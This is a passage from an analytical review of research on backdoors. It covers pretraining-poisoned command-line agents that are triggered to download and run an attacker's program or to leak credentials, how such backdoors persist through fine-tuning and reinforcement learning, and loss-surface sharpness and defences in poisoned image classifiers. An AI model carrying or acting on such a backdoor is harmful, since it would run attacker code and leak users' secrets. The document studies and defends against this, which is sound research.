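Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor makes the model download and run an attacker's program.

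They tested two triggers, a rare string and ordinary text that can occur in a user's request. They wrote the poisoned documents in two styles, A and B in the table. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. The results are for the largest model, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and style of poison | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
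|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, style A | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, style A | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary text, style B | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, style B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The strongest backdoor clearly survived, but two of the four were at or near zero. In the tests, the ordinary-text triggers appeared in requests to set something up, while the rare string appeared in requests for an unrelated task, so the gap between the triggers may partly reflect the requests.

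The strongest combination's final success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping rare associations through post-training. The middle model's results ranged from 24% to 84% across seeds, so the exact trend is uncertain.

The backdoor's survival through preference training is weaker evidence of its durability than it appears, because this stage changed the model very little. Supervised fine-tuning took about 11,200 steps, while preference training took about 220 at a peak learning rate 40 times lower. With an Adam-type optimiser, the sum of the learning rates roughly limits how far each parameter can move, and that sum was about 2,000 times smaller for preference training. Reinforcement learning used only about 60 batches of tasks.

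In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to install a backdoor in three coding agents, which then leaked credentials on 100% of triggered test inputs. They then gave the agents 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows the success rates of these ordinary backdoors, with one attempt per input.

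| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. In another test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test had only 100 triggered inputs, so chance could easily explain a difference of six successes. Zhan and colleagues say that the cause and reproducibility of such increases remain unresolved.

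### Absorption by clean steps

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi et al., 2026) treats forgetting as a possible defence. In its setting, different people carry out successive training steps, and some of them submit poisoned updates. "Absorption" means the loss of a backdoor during honest steps.

They describe training as a contest between two counts. The injection lifespan τ is the number of poisoned steps needed to raise the success rate above a threshold. The absorption lifespan π is the largest number of consecutive honest steps that the backdoor can endure before falling below it. Let p be the probability that a step is poisoned and q = 1 − p the probability that it is honest. If honest steps do not undo partial progress, the expected time to install the backdoor is τ/p. If a single honest step wipes out all progress, it is

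(1 − p^τ)/(q × p^τ)

With τ = 2 and p = 1%, installing the backdoor takes an average of 200 steps in the favourable case for the attacker, two of them poisoned, and about 10,100 steps in the unfavourable case, 101 of them poisoned. If poison is ten times rarer, the number of poisoned steps stays at two in the favourable case but rises to about 1,000 in the unfavourable one. The near-constant poison count in language models therefore fits the assumption that honest steps preserve most of the attacker's progress.

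Once the backdoor works, the model must go through π + 1 honest steps in a row to absorb it. The expected time is

(1 − q^(π+1))/(p × q^(π+1))

Seddik and colleagues estimated τ = 2 and π = 27 for an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, using a threshold of 50% success. At these values, absorption takes about 33 steps if 1% of steps are poisoned, but more than 500 million if half are. When half the participants in their experiment were malicious, absorption alone left the backdoor's success rate at 99.5%. Checking 10% of the steps and choosing offenders less often reduced it to 7.2%.

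The study did not test language models, and there is little reason to expect 28 steps to be enough for one. It also treats a backdoor as absorbed once it falls below the threshold, even if traces remain. In the case favourable to the attacker, the backdoor then needs only one more poisoned step to work again.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found signs that a language model can keep traces of a backdoor after it has been removed. They installed a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the model on a different, known backdoor to see if this would overwrite the first. Across 115 experiments, this fine-tuning erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to produce the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the remaining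 backdoors. But in one cleaned model, the intermediate layers still promoted words associated with the old trigger.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count success differently. If an agent has a 5% chance of running the malicious command on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 32 independent attempts. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the strongest backdoor's final success rate was 93% over 32 attempts but 51% for a single attempt. For the rare string with the same style of poison, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. The single-attempt figures are the ones to compare with the 7–20% that Zhan and colleagues report.

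The starting points also differ. The agents backdoored during fine-tuning had already learned the format of their tasks, and their backdoors began with a 100% success rate, so clean training could only lower it. The pretrained models had not yet learned the format in which the researchers tested them. For the strongest backdoor, the average success rate rose from 30% to 92% during supervised fine-tuning, probably because the models were learning to respond as agents. This rise could hide a simultaneous weakening of the association between the trigger and the behavior, so "survival" in this study means that the finished agent still has a backdoor, even if post-training weakened it.

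The experiments also differ greatly in the amount of poison. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, each model was trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tested much lower rates with the rare string. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents, the finished agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts. That result comes from a single run, and with 0.01% poison the agent ran the command on only 0.8% of prompts. Still, the result suggests that enough poison to install a simple backdoor in pretraining may leave very little of a more complex one after post-training.

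The content of the clean training probably matters at least as much as its length. Suppose a linear model outputs θ₁ + θ₂ when the trigger is present and θ₁ when it is absent, and misbehaves if the output exceeds 0.5. With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, the model has a backdoor and misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they give θ₂ no gradient. If their desired output is 0, training leaves the backdoor unchanged. If their desired output is −1, which trains the model more strongly against the behaviour, θ₁ falls to −1. The triggered output then falls to 0 and the misbehaviour stops, even though θ₂ is still 1.

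This fits how quickly training on German questions with English answers succeeded, and the traces of the old trigger in a model that no longer acts on it. It also fits a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others, cited by Souly and colleagues, in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training after being planted in pretraining, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training directly discourages harmful answers but does little to discourage gibberish after an obscure phrase. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks that never contain the trigger would likewise do little to correct the backdoor.

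Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as further evidence that pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but the only pretrained models on which Souly and colleagues tested this were Pythia models, and there they found the opposite. None of the studies varied the type of backdoor, the amount of poison and the clean training independently of one another. A direct test could give the models that learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents the same post-training as the command-line agents, and measure single-attempt success after each stage.

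## The loss surface around a poisoned model

Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor may depend partly on the shape of the loss surface around the trained model. The loss surface is the graph of the loss over all possible parameter values. With two parameters, it looks like a landscape whose height is the loss, and training moves downhill. A minimum is sharp if it lies in a narrow valley, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot, and flat if it lies in a broad valley, where the same change raises the loss only a little.

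Some researchers claim that backdoored models end up in sharper minima than clean models. The evidence conflicts, in part because different studies compute sharpness on different data.

### How researchers measure sharpness

The 18-layer image classifiers in most of these studies have about 11 million parameters, so the Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. Researchers therefore summarise it with its largest eigenvalue, λmax, which is the largest curvature in any direction, and its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

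*Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning, estimates λmax by *power iteration*, which avoids building the Hessian H. The method starts with a random direction v and repeatedly replaces it with Hv, rescaled to length 1. Software can compute Hv directly because it is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. If the curvatures are 10 and 1, each round multiplies the ratio of v's steep component to its shallow one by ten, so three rounds multiply it by a thousand. The length of Hv is then very close to 10, which is λmax.

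A standard method estimates the trace of H by averaging v · Hv over random vectors v whose entries are each 1 or −1. If H has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), the vector (1, 1) gives 2.2 and (1, −1) gives 1.8, which average to the exact trace, 2.

### Which data the Hessian describes

A Hessian belongs to a dataset as well as to a model. Studies of backdoors use three kinds of data:

- clean inputs with their correct labels
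- poisoned inputs, which contain the trigger and have the attacker's label
- inputs that contain the trigger but have their true label, which a backdoored model gets wrong

The curvature that limits the learning rate is that of the training mixture of clean and poisoned data.

A linear model shows how much the choice matters. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is the trigger. Clean examples have x₂ = 0 and the label 1. Poisoned examples, 1% of the data, have x₂ = 10 and the label −1. The model fits every example exactly when θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −0.2.

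| Data | λmax | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoned, attacker's label | 101 | 0 |
| Triggered, true label | 101 | 20.1 |
| Training mixture | 1.1 | 0 |

The loss around the model is flat or sharp depending on the data. The curvature of a linear regression's loss does not depend on the model's parameters, so a model without the backdoor (θ₂ = 0) has exactly the same values of λmax, and sharpness cannot reveal the backdoor in this case.

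In a neural network, the curvature depends on the parameters and usually on the labels too. One part of the Hessian contains the error for each class multiplied by the curvature of the network's score for that class. If a backdoored network gives the attacker's class a probability of 99% on some pictures, the error for that class is −0.01 with the attacker's label and 0.99 with the true label. Replacing the attacker's label with the true one can therefore make this part about 100 times as large, with no change to the network.

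### Evidence that backdoors sharpen the minimum

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) compares a clean 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with networks given four different backdoors by poisoning 10% of the training images. The Hessian on clean training data had a λmax of 20.1 for the clean network and between 564 and 716 for the backdoored ones. The researchers suggest that a backdoored network reaches a sharper minimum because it has to learn two data distributions, one clean and one poisoned. The linear model above also learns both without becoming sharper on clean data, so this explanation needs some further property of deep networks.

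A follow-up by Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, tracked λmax during training. The gap in λmax between clean and backdoored networks became clear after about 100 epochs, when accuracy and attack success had nearly levelled off. The learning rate also dropped tenfold at that point, and a lower learning rate allows training to remain stable at higher curvature. This could help explain when the gap appeared, but not why it exists if the clean network followed the same schedule.

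The two papers should not count as independent confirmation. Both report identical values of λmax, the trace and the attack success rate for four attacks. The 2023 paper describes the data as clean, while the 2024 paper describes them as training inputs, including the triggered ones, with their true labels. The figures after backdoor removal also match, although the papers use different removal methods. It is therefore unclear which data and removal method the figures come from.

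The idea that backdoors increase sharpness predates both papers. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* cites a 2020 argument that backdoors add unusually large eigenvalues to the Hessian. It also cites researchers who created backdoors in 2022 by editing a network's weights directly and obtained eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. So even if ordinary poisoning tends to produce high curvature, a backdoor can exist without it.

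### What the smoothness theorem proves

Karim and colleagues (2024) support their measurements with a theorem about how fast gradients change. A gradient is L-Lipschitz if moving the parameters by any distance changes it by at most L times that distance, which means the curvature of the loss never exceeds L. Let L_c be this limit for clean examples and L_b the limit for triggered examples with true labels. According to the theorem, L_c is smaller than L_b, and L_b limits the curvature over both groups together.

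Karim and colleagues consider the gradients at the parameters of a backdoored network. A triggered image with its true label has a large gradient there because the network misclassifies it. A small change to the few parameters that detect the trigger would correct the classification, so this gradient would shrink quickly, while the gradients of clean images would hardly change. They conclude that L_b must be larger than L_c.

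A loss with a higher upper limit on its curvature can still have a flatter minimum. Suppose one loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere, and another has a curvature of 0.1 at its minimum that rises to 5 on a slope some distance away. The upper limit is 1 for the first and 5 for the second, but the second has the flatter minimum.

The limit also cannot be used to distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, because it holds for all parameter values in the region considered. If that region includes the clean network's parameters, L_b also limits the clean network's curvature on the same data. The theorem gives the clean network a smaller limit only because it leaves the triggered pictures out of that network's loss.

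Even the inequality between L_c and L_b does not follow from the argument. A Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of parameter values, and clean gradients may change faster between some other pair. The argument does make it plausible that the loss on triggered pictures with true labels can change quickly near a backdoored network. That network is not at a minimum of this loss, because the argument assumes a large gradient there.

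### Different results from BackdoorBench

In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues measured sharpness separately on clean and poisoned data, using 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. They based each estimate on 1,024 images, while Karim and colleagues used a single batch of 200 for their 2024 estimates.

Most of Wu and colleagues' backdoored networks were in relatively flat regions of the clean loss. WaNet was an exception, with a λmax of 176.2, which they call very sharp. All four backdoored networks in the natural-gradient paper had values more than three times as high. Wu and colleagues do not compare their values with a clean network's in the text, so even the networks in relatively flat regions could be sharper than normal.

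The sharpness of the loss on poisoned data depended on the type of trigger. SIG, TrojanNN and an attack with a low-frequency pattern, which all add the same trigger to every picture, produced a poisoned loss even flatter than the clean loss. The poisoned loss could be very sharp when the trigger varied from picture to picture, as in WaNet, SSBA and the Input-Aware attack. BadNets was an exception, because it uses a fixed patch but had a very sharp poisoned loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that its trigger strongly activates one path through the network.

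They also suggest that a flat poisoned loss partly explains why fixed triggers work so well on new pictures. High confidence in the network's prediction could produce the same flatness. In classification, part of the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a class. This factor is 0.09 at 90% confidence but only 0.0001 at 99.99%. A network that is almost certain of the attacker's label can therefore have a very flat poisoned loss, whatever trigger is used.

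The two groups disagree most clearly about how sharp networks are after a defence. Adversarial neuron pruning is a defence that removes the neurons that do the most harm when changed slightly. In the 2024 paper by Karim and colleagues, it reduced λmax from 574 to 8 for BadNets and from 716 to 9 for Blend. Wu and colleagues found instead that pruning made networks with these two backdoors sharper, on both clean and poisoned data. Differences in the data or the training might explain the conflict, but nobody has repeated both measurements on the same networks.

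### When curvature is a poor guide

After a small move δ from the current parameters, the loss changes by approximately

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient. At a minimum g is zero, so the Hessian alone determines how quickly the loss rises. Elsewhere the slope can matter more. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100, a step of 0.001 changes the loss by 0.001 through the slope and by only 0.00005 through the curvature. The curvature does not catch up until the step reaches 0.02.

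Wu and colleagues warn that Hessians computed on poisoned data make no sense for a network after a defence. The network no longer gives the attacker's label to triggered images, so it is not at a minimum of the poisoned loss. The same objection applies to a backdoored network evaluated on triggered images with their true labels.

Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, which makes both summary numbers harder to interpret. For example, eigenvalues of 5 and −4 give a trace of 1, which suggests a flat surface even though the loss curves strongly in both directions. The 2024 paper relies on the trace being at least as large as λmax, which is guaranteed only when no eigenvalue is negative.

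Sharpness can change even when the model's behaviour does not. Consider a tiny network with one ReLU unit:

output = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x)

Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and its only training example has x = 1 and y = 1. Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly, and the largest curvature of the loss at such a point is λmax = w₁² + w₂². This equals 2 when both weights are 1, but about 100 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The second network is therefore about 50 times as sharp as the first, although both give the same output for every input. In large ReLU networks, multiplying the weights entering a unit by a positive factor and dividing the weights leaving it by the same factor can also change the sharpness without changing the output.

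A difference in λmax between a clean and a backdoored network could therefore come partly from the sizes of their weights. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) mention ASAM, a training method whose search for a flat loss surface does not depend on how the weights are scaled. But neither Karim and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report a measure of sharpness that accounts for this scaling.

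### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

A network with a backdoor usually already fits clean data well. The gradient of its loss on clean data is therefore close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning on clean images barely changes the network. Zhu and colleagues found that all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network with the Blend backdoor had tiny gradients, which were no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger.

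Their method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimisation. This technique looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of clean pictures and move the parameters a short distance uphill.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
3. Return to the original parameters and take a normal training step with the new gradient.

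The gradient at the displaced point can be large even when the gradient at the original point is nearly zero. In a bowl of constant curvature, displacements to opposite sides produce steps that cancel. If the curvature is higher on one side, the step from that side is larger, so the parameters drift towards the flatter side.

FT-SAM also moves larger weights further in the uphill step. A weight of 2 moves 16 times as far as a weight of 0.5 with the same gradient. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor tended to have large weights. After FT-SAM, the weights were smaller overall, and the neurons with the largest weights had changed most.

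Tests of the method used a clean dataset 5% as large as the training set. The CIFAR-10 results are averaged over ten attacks and the Tiny ImageNet results over eight.

| Dataset | Measure | Backdoored | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Attack success | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
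| Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

The averages for ordinary fine-tuning don't show how widely its results varied by attack. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.3% but left Blend's at 82% and the low-frequency attack's at 94%. FT-SAM reduced the success rates of all ten attacks to below 5%.

### Does removing a backdoor require a flatter minimum?

FT-SAM's success fits the claim that backdoors lie in sharp minima, but does not prove it. Zhu and colleagues explain their results by the sizes of the neurons' weights, and they do not measure the Hessian in their main experiments. A method that moves a network far from its starting point could destroy a backdoor even if that point was not sharp.

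The natural-gradient paper does measure the Hessian before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives λmax, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Backdoored | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 574 (100%) | 4.4 (4.9%) | 556 (98%) |
| Blend | 716 (100%) | 4.7 (4.8%) | 542 (97%) |
| Trojan | 616 (100%) | 3.4 (3.8%) | 613 (96%) |
| Dynamic | 564 (100%) | 2.3 (4.7%) | 447 (94%) |

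Sharpness and attack success fell together when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, and both stayed high when they fine-tuned only the last layer. The association is strong, but both changes could result from how much the weights moved. The fully fine-tuned networks were less accurate than the clean network. They were also flatter than the clean network, whose λmax was 20.1, so a network does not have to be that flat to be free of a backdoor.

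The table also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning. In their experiment, the Blend attack still had an 88% success rate after fine-tuning on clean data equal to 1% of the training set, compared with 4.8% in the table. Both studies used the same networks, dataset, poison rate, number of epochs and stated learning rate, but clean accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and by 6.5 points in the natural-gradient study. Fine-tuning apparently changed the network much more in the natural-gradient study, and the stated settings do not explain why.

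The 2024 method provides a more direct test because it fine-tunes a network with a penalty on an estimate of the trace. Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate after removal was 1.5% with this flatness penalty and 4.6% without it. The penalty helped, but most of the removal happened without it. Ordinary fine-tuning may still have flattened the loss around these networks, so the comparison shows only that a backdoor can be removed without a flatness penalty.

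Karim and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and penalises sharpness while training the backdoored network. As the penalty increased, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 96%, 88% and then 76%, while clean accuracy fell by only about one point. Flatness made this backdoor harder to learn but did not prevent it. The defence then reduced the success rate to 7%.

### Backdoors in flat directions

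Two studies from 2026 give further reasons to doubt that sharpness is an essential feature of backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* examines a model small enough for the researchers to compute its full Hessian. They trained it on clean data, then added a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. They located the backdoor by comparing the weights before and after this second stage, and found that the weights had changed mostly in flat directions.

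The gradients followed a similar pattern when the researchers ranked the Hessian's directions from sharpest to flattest and added up the squared gradient length along them, separately for clean and backdoor examples. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the total for clean examples, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% for backdoor examples. This agrees with the quadratic law, in which a poisoned gradient moves the parameters furthest where the clean loss is flattest. The result comes from one toy model and one trigger, but it shows how λmax can fail to reveal a backdoor, because the sharpest direction may have little to do with the trigger.

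*BadCLIP++* (2026) studies backdoors in models that learn to match pictures with text. It measures the curvature of the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's intended output. The largest curvature, λmax, was 160,000 for the paper's new attack and 327,000 for an earlier one. The paper reports that the flatter backdoor is less likely to disappear during fine-tuning.

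This is what we would expect from the parabola. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a fixed distance along the steepest direction, halving the curvature halves the rise in the backdoor loss. A flatter loss on poisoned data therefore helps the attacker. Defenders try to flatten the loss on clean data, and the two aims are compatible because the losses are different. λmax is also hard to compare across studies, since even the flatter backdoor has a value more than 200 times those in the natural-gradient paper.

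### Low-loss paths between models

Sharpness describes the loss surface only near a model. Researchers who study mode connectivity look for a path of low loss between two separately trained models. The straight line between them often crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path may avoid it.

For example, in the tiny ReLU network, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both fit the training example perfectly. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 5.05, so the output is 25.5 instead of 1 and the loss is about 300. The curve w₁w₂ = 1 also joins the two points, and the loss is zero everywhere along it. In a large network, researchers can look for such a curve by fixing its two ends and training one or more points in between to lower the average loss along it.

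In 2020, Pu Zhao, Pin-Yu Chen and others used mode connectivity to repair backdoored models. According to Wu and colleagues, Zhao's team showed that a path trained on a small set of clean examples can effectively remove a backdoor. Training on clean examples keeps the ordinary task working along the path but does nothing to preserve the response to the trigger.

Karim and colleagues compared this repair method with their own in the 2024 paper. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this repair method reduced the average attack success rate from almost 100% to 8%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 92% to 81%. On a traffic-sign dataset, the average attack success rate after repair was 9%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell from 97% to 92%.

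The training loss can rise along a path where the loss on clean data stays low. In the linear model with a trigger, changing θ₂ from −0.2 to 0 removes the backdoor and leaves the clean loss at zero. The loss on poisoned examples rises from 0 to 2 along this path, so gradient descent on the poisoned dataset would move the model back towards the backdoor.
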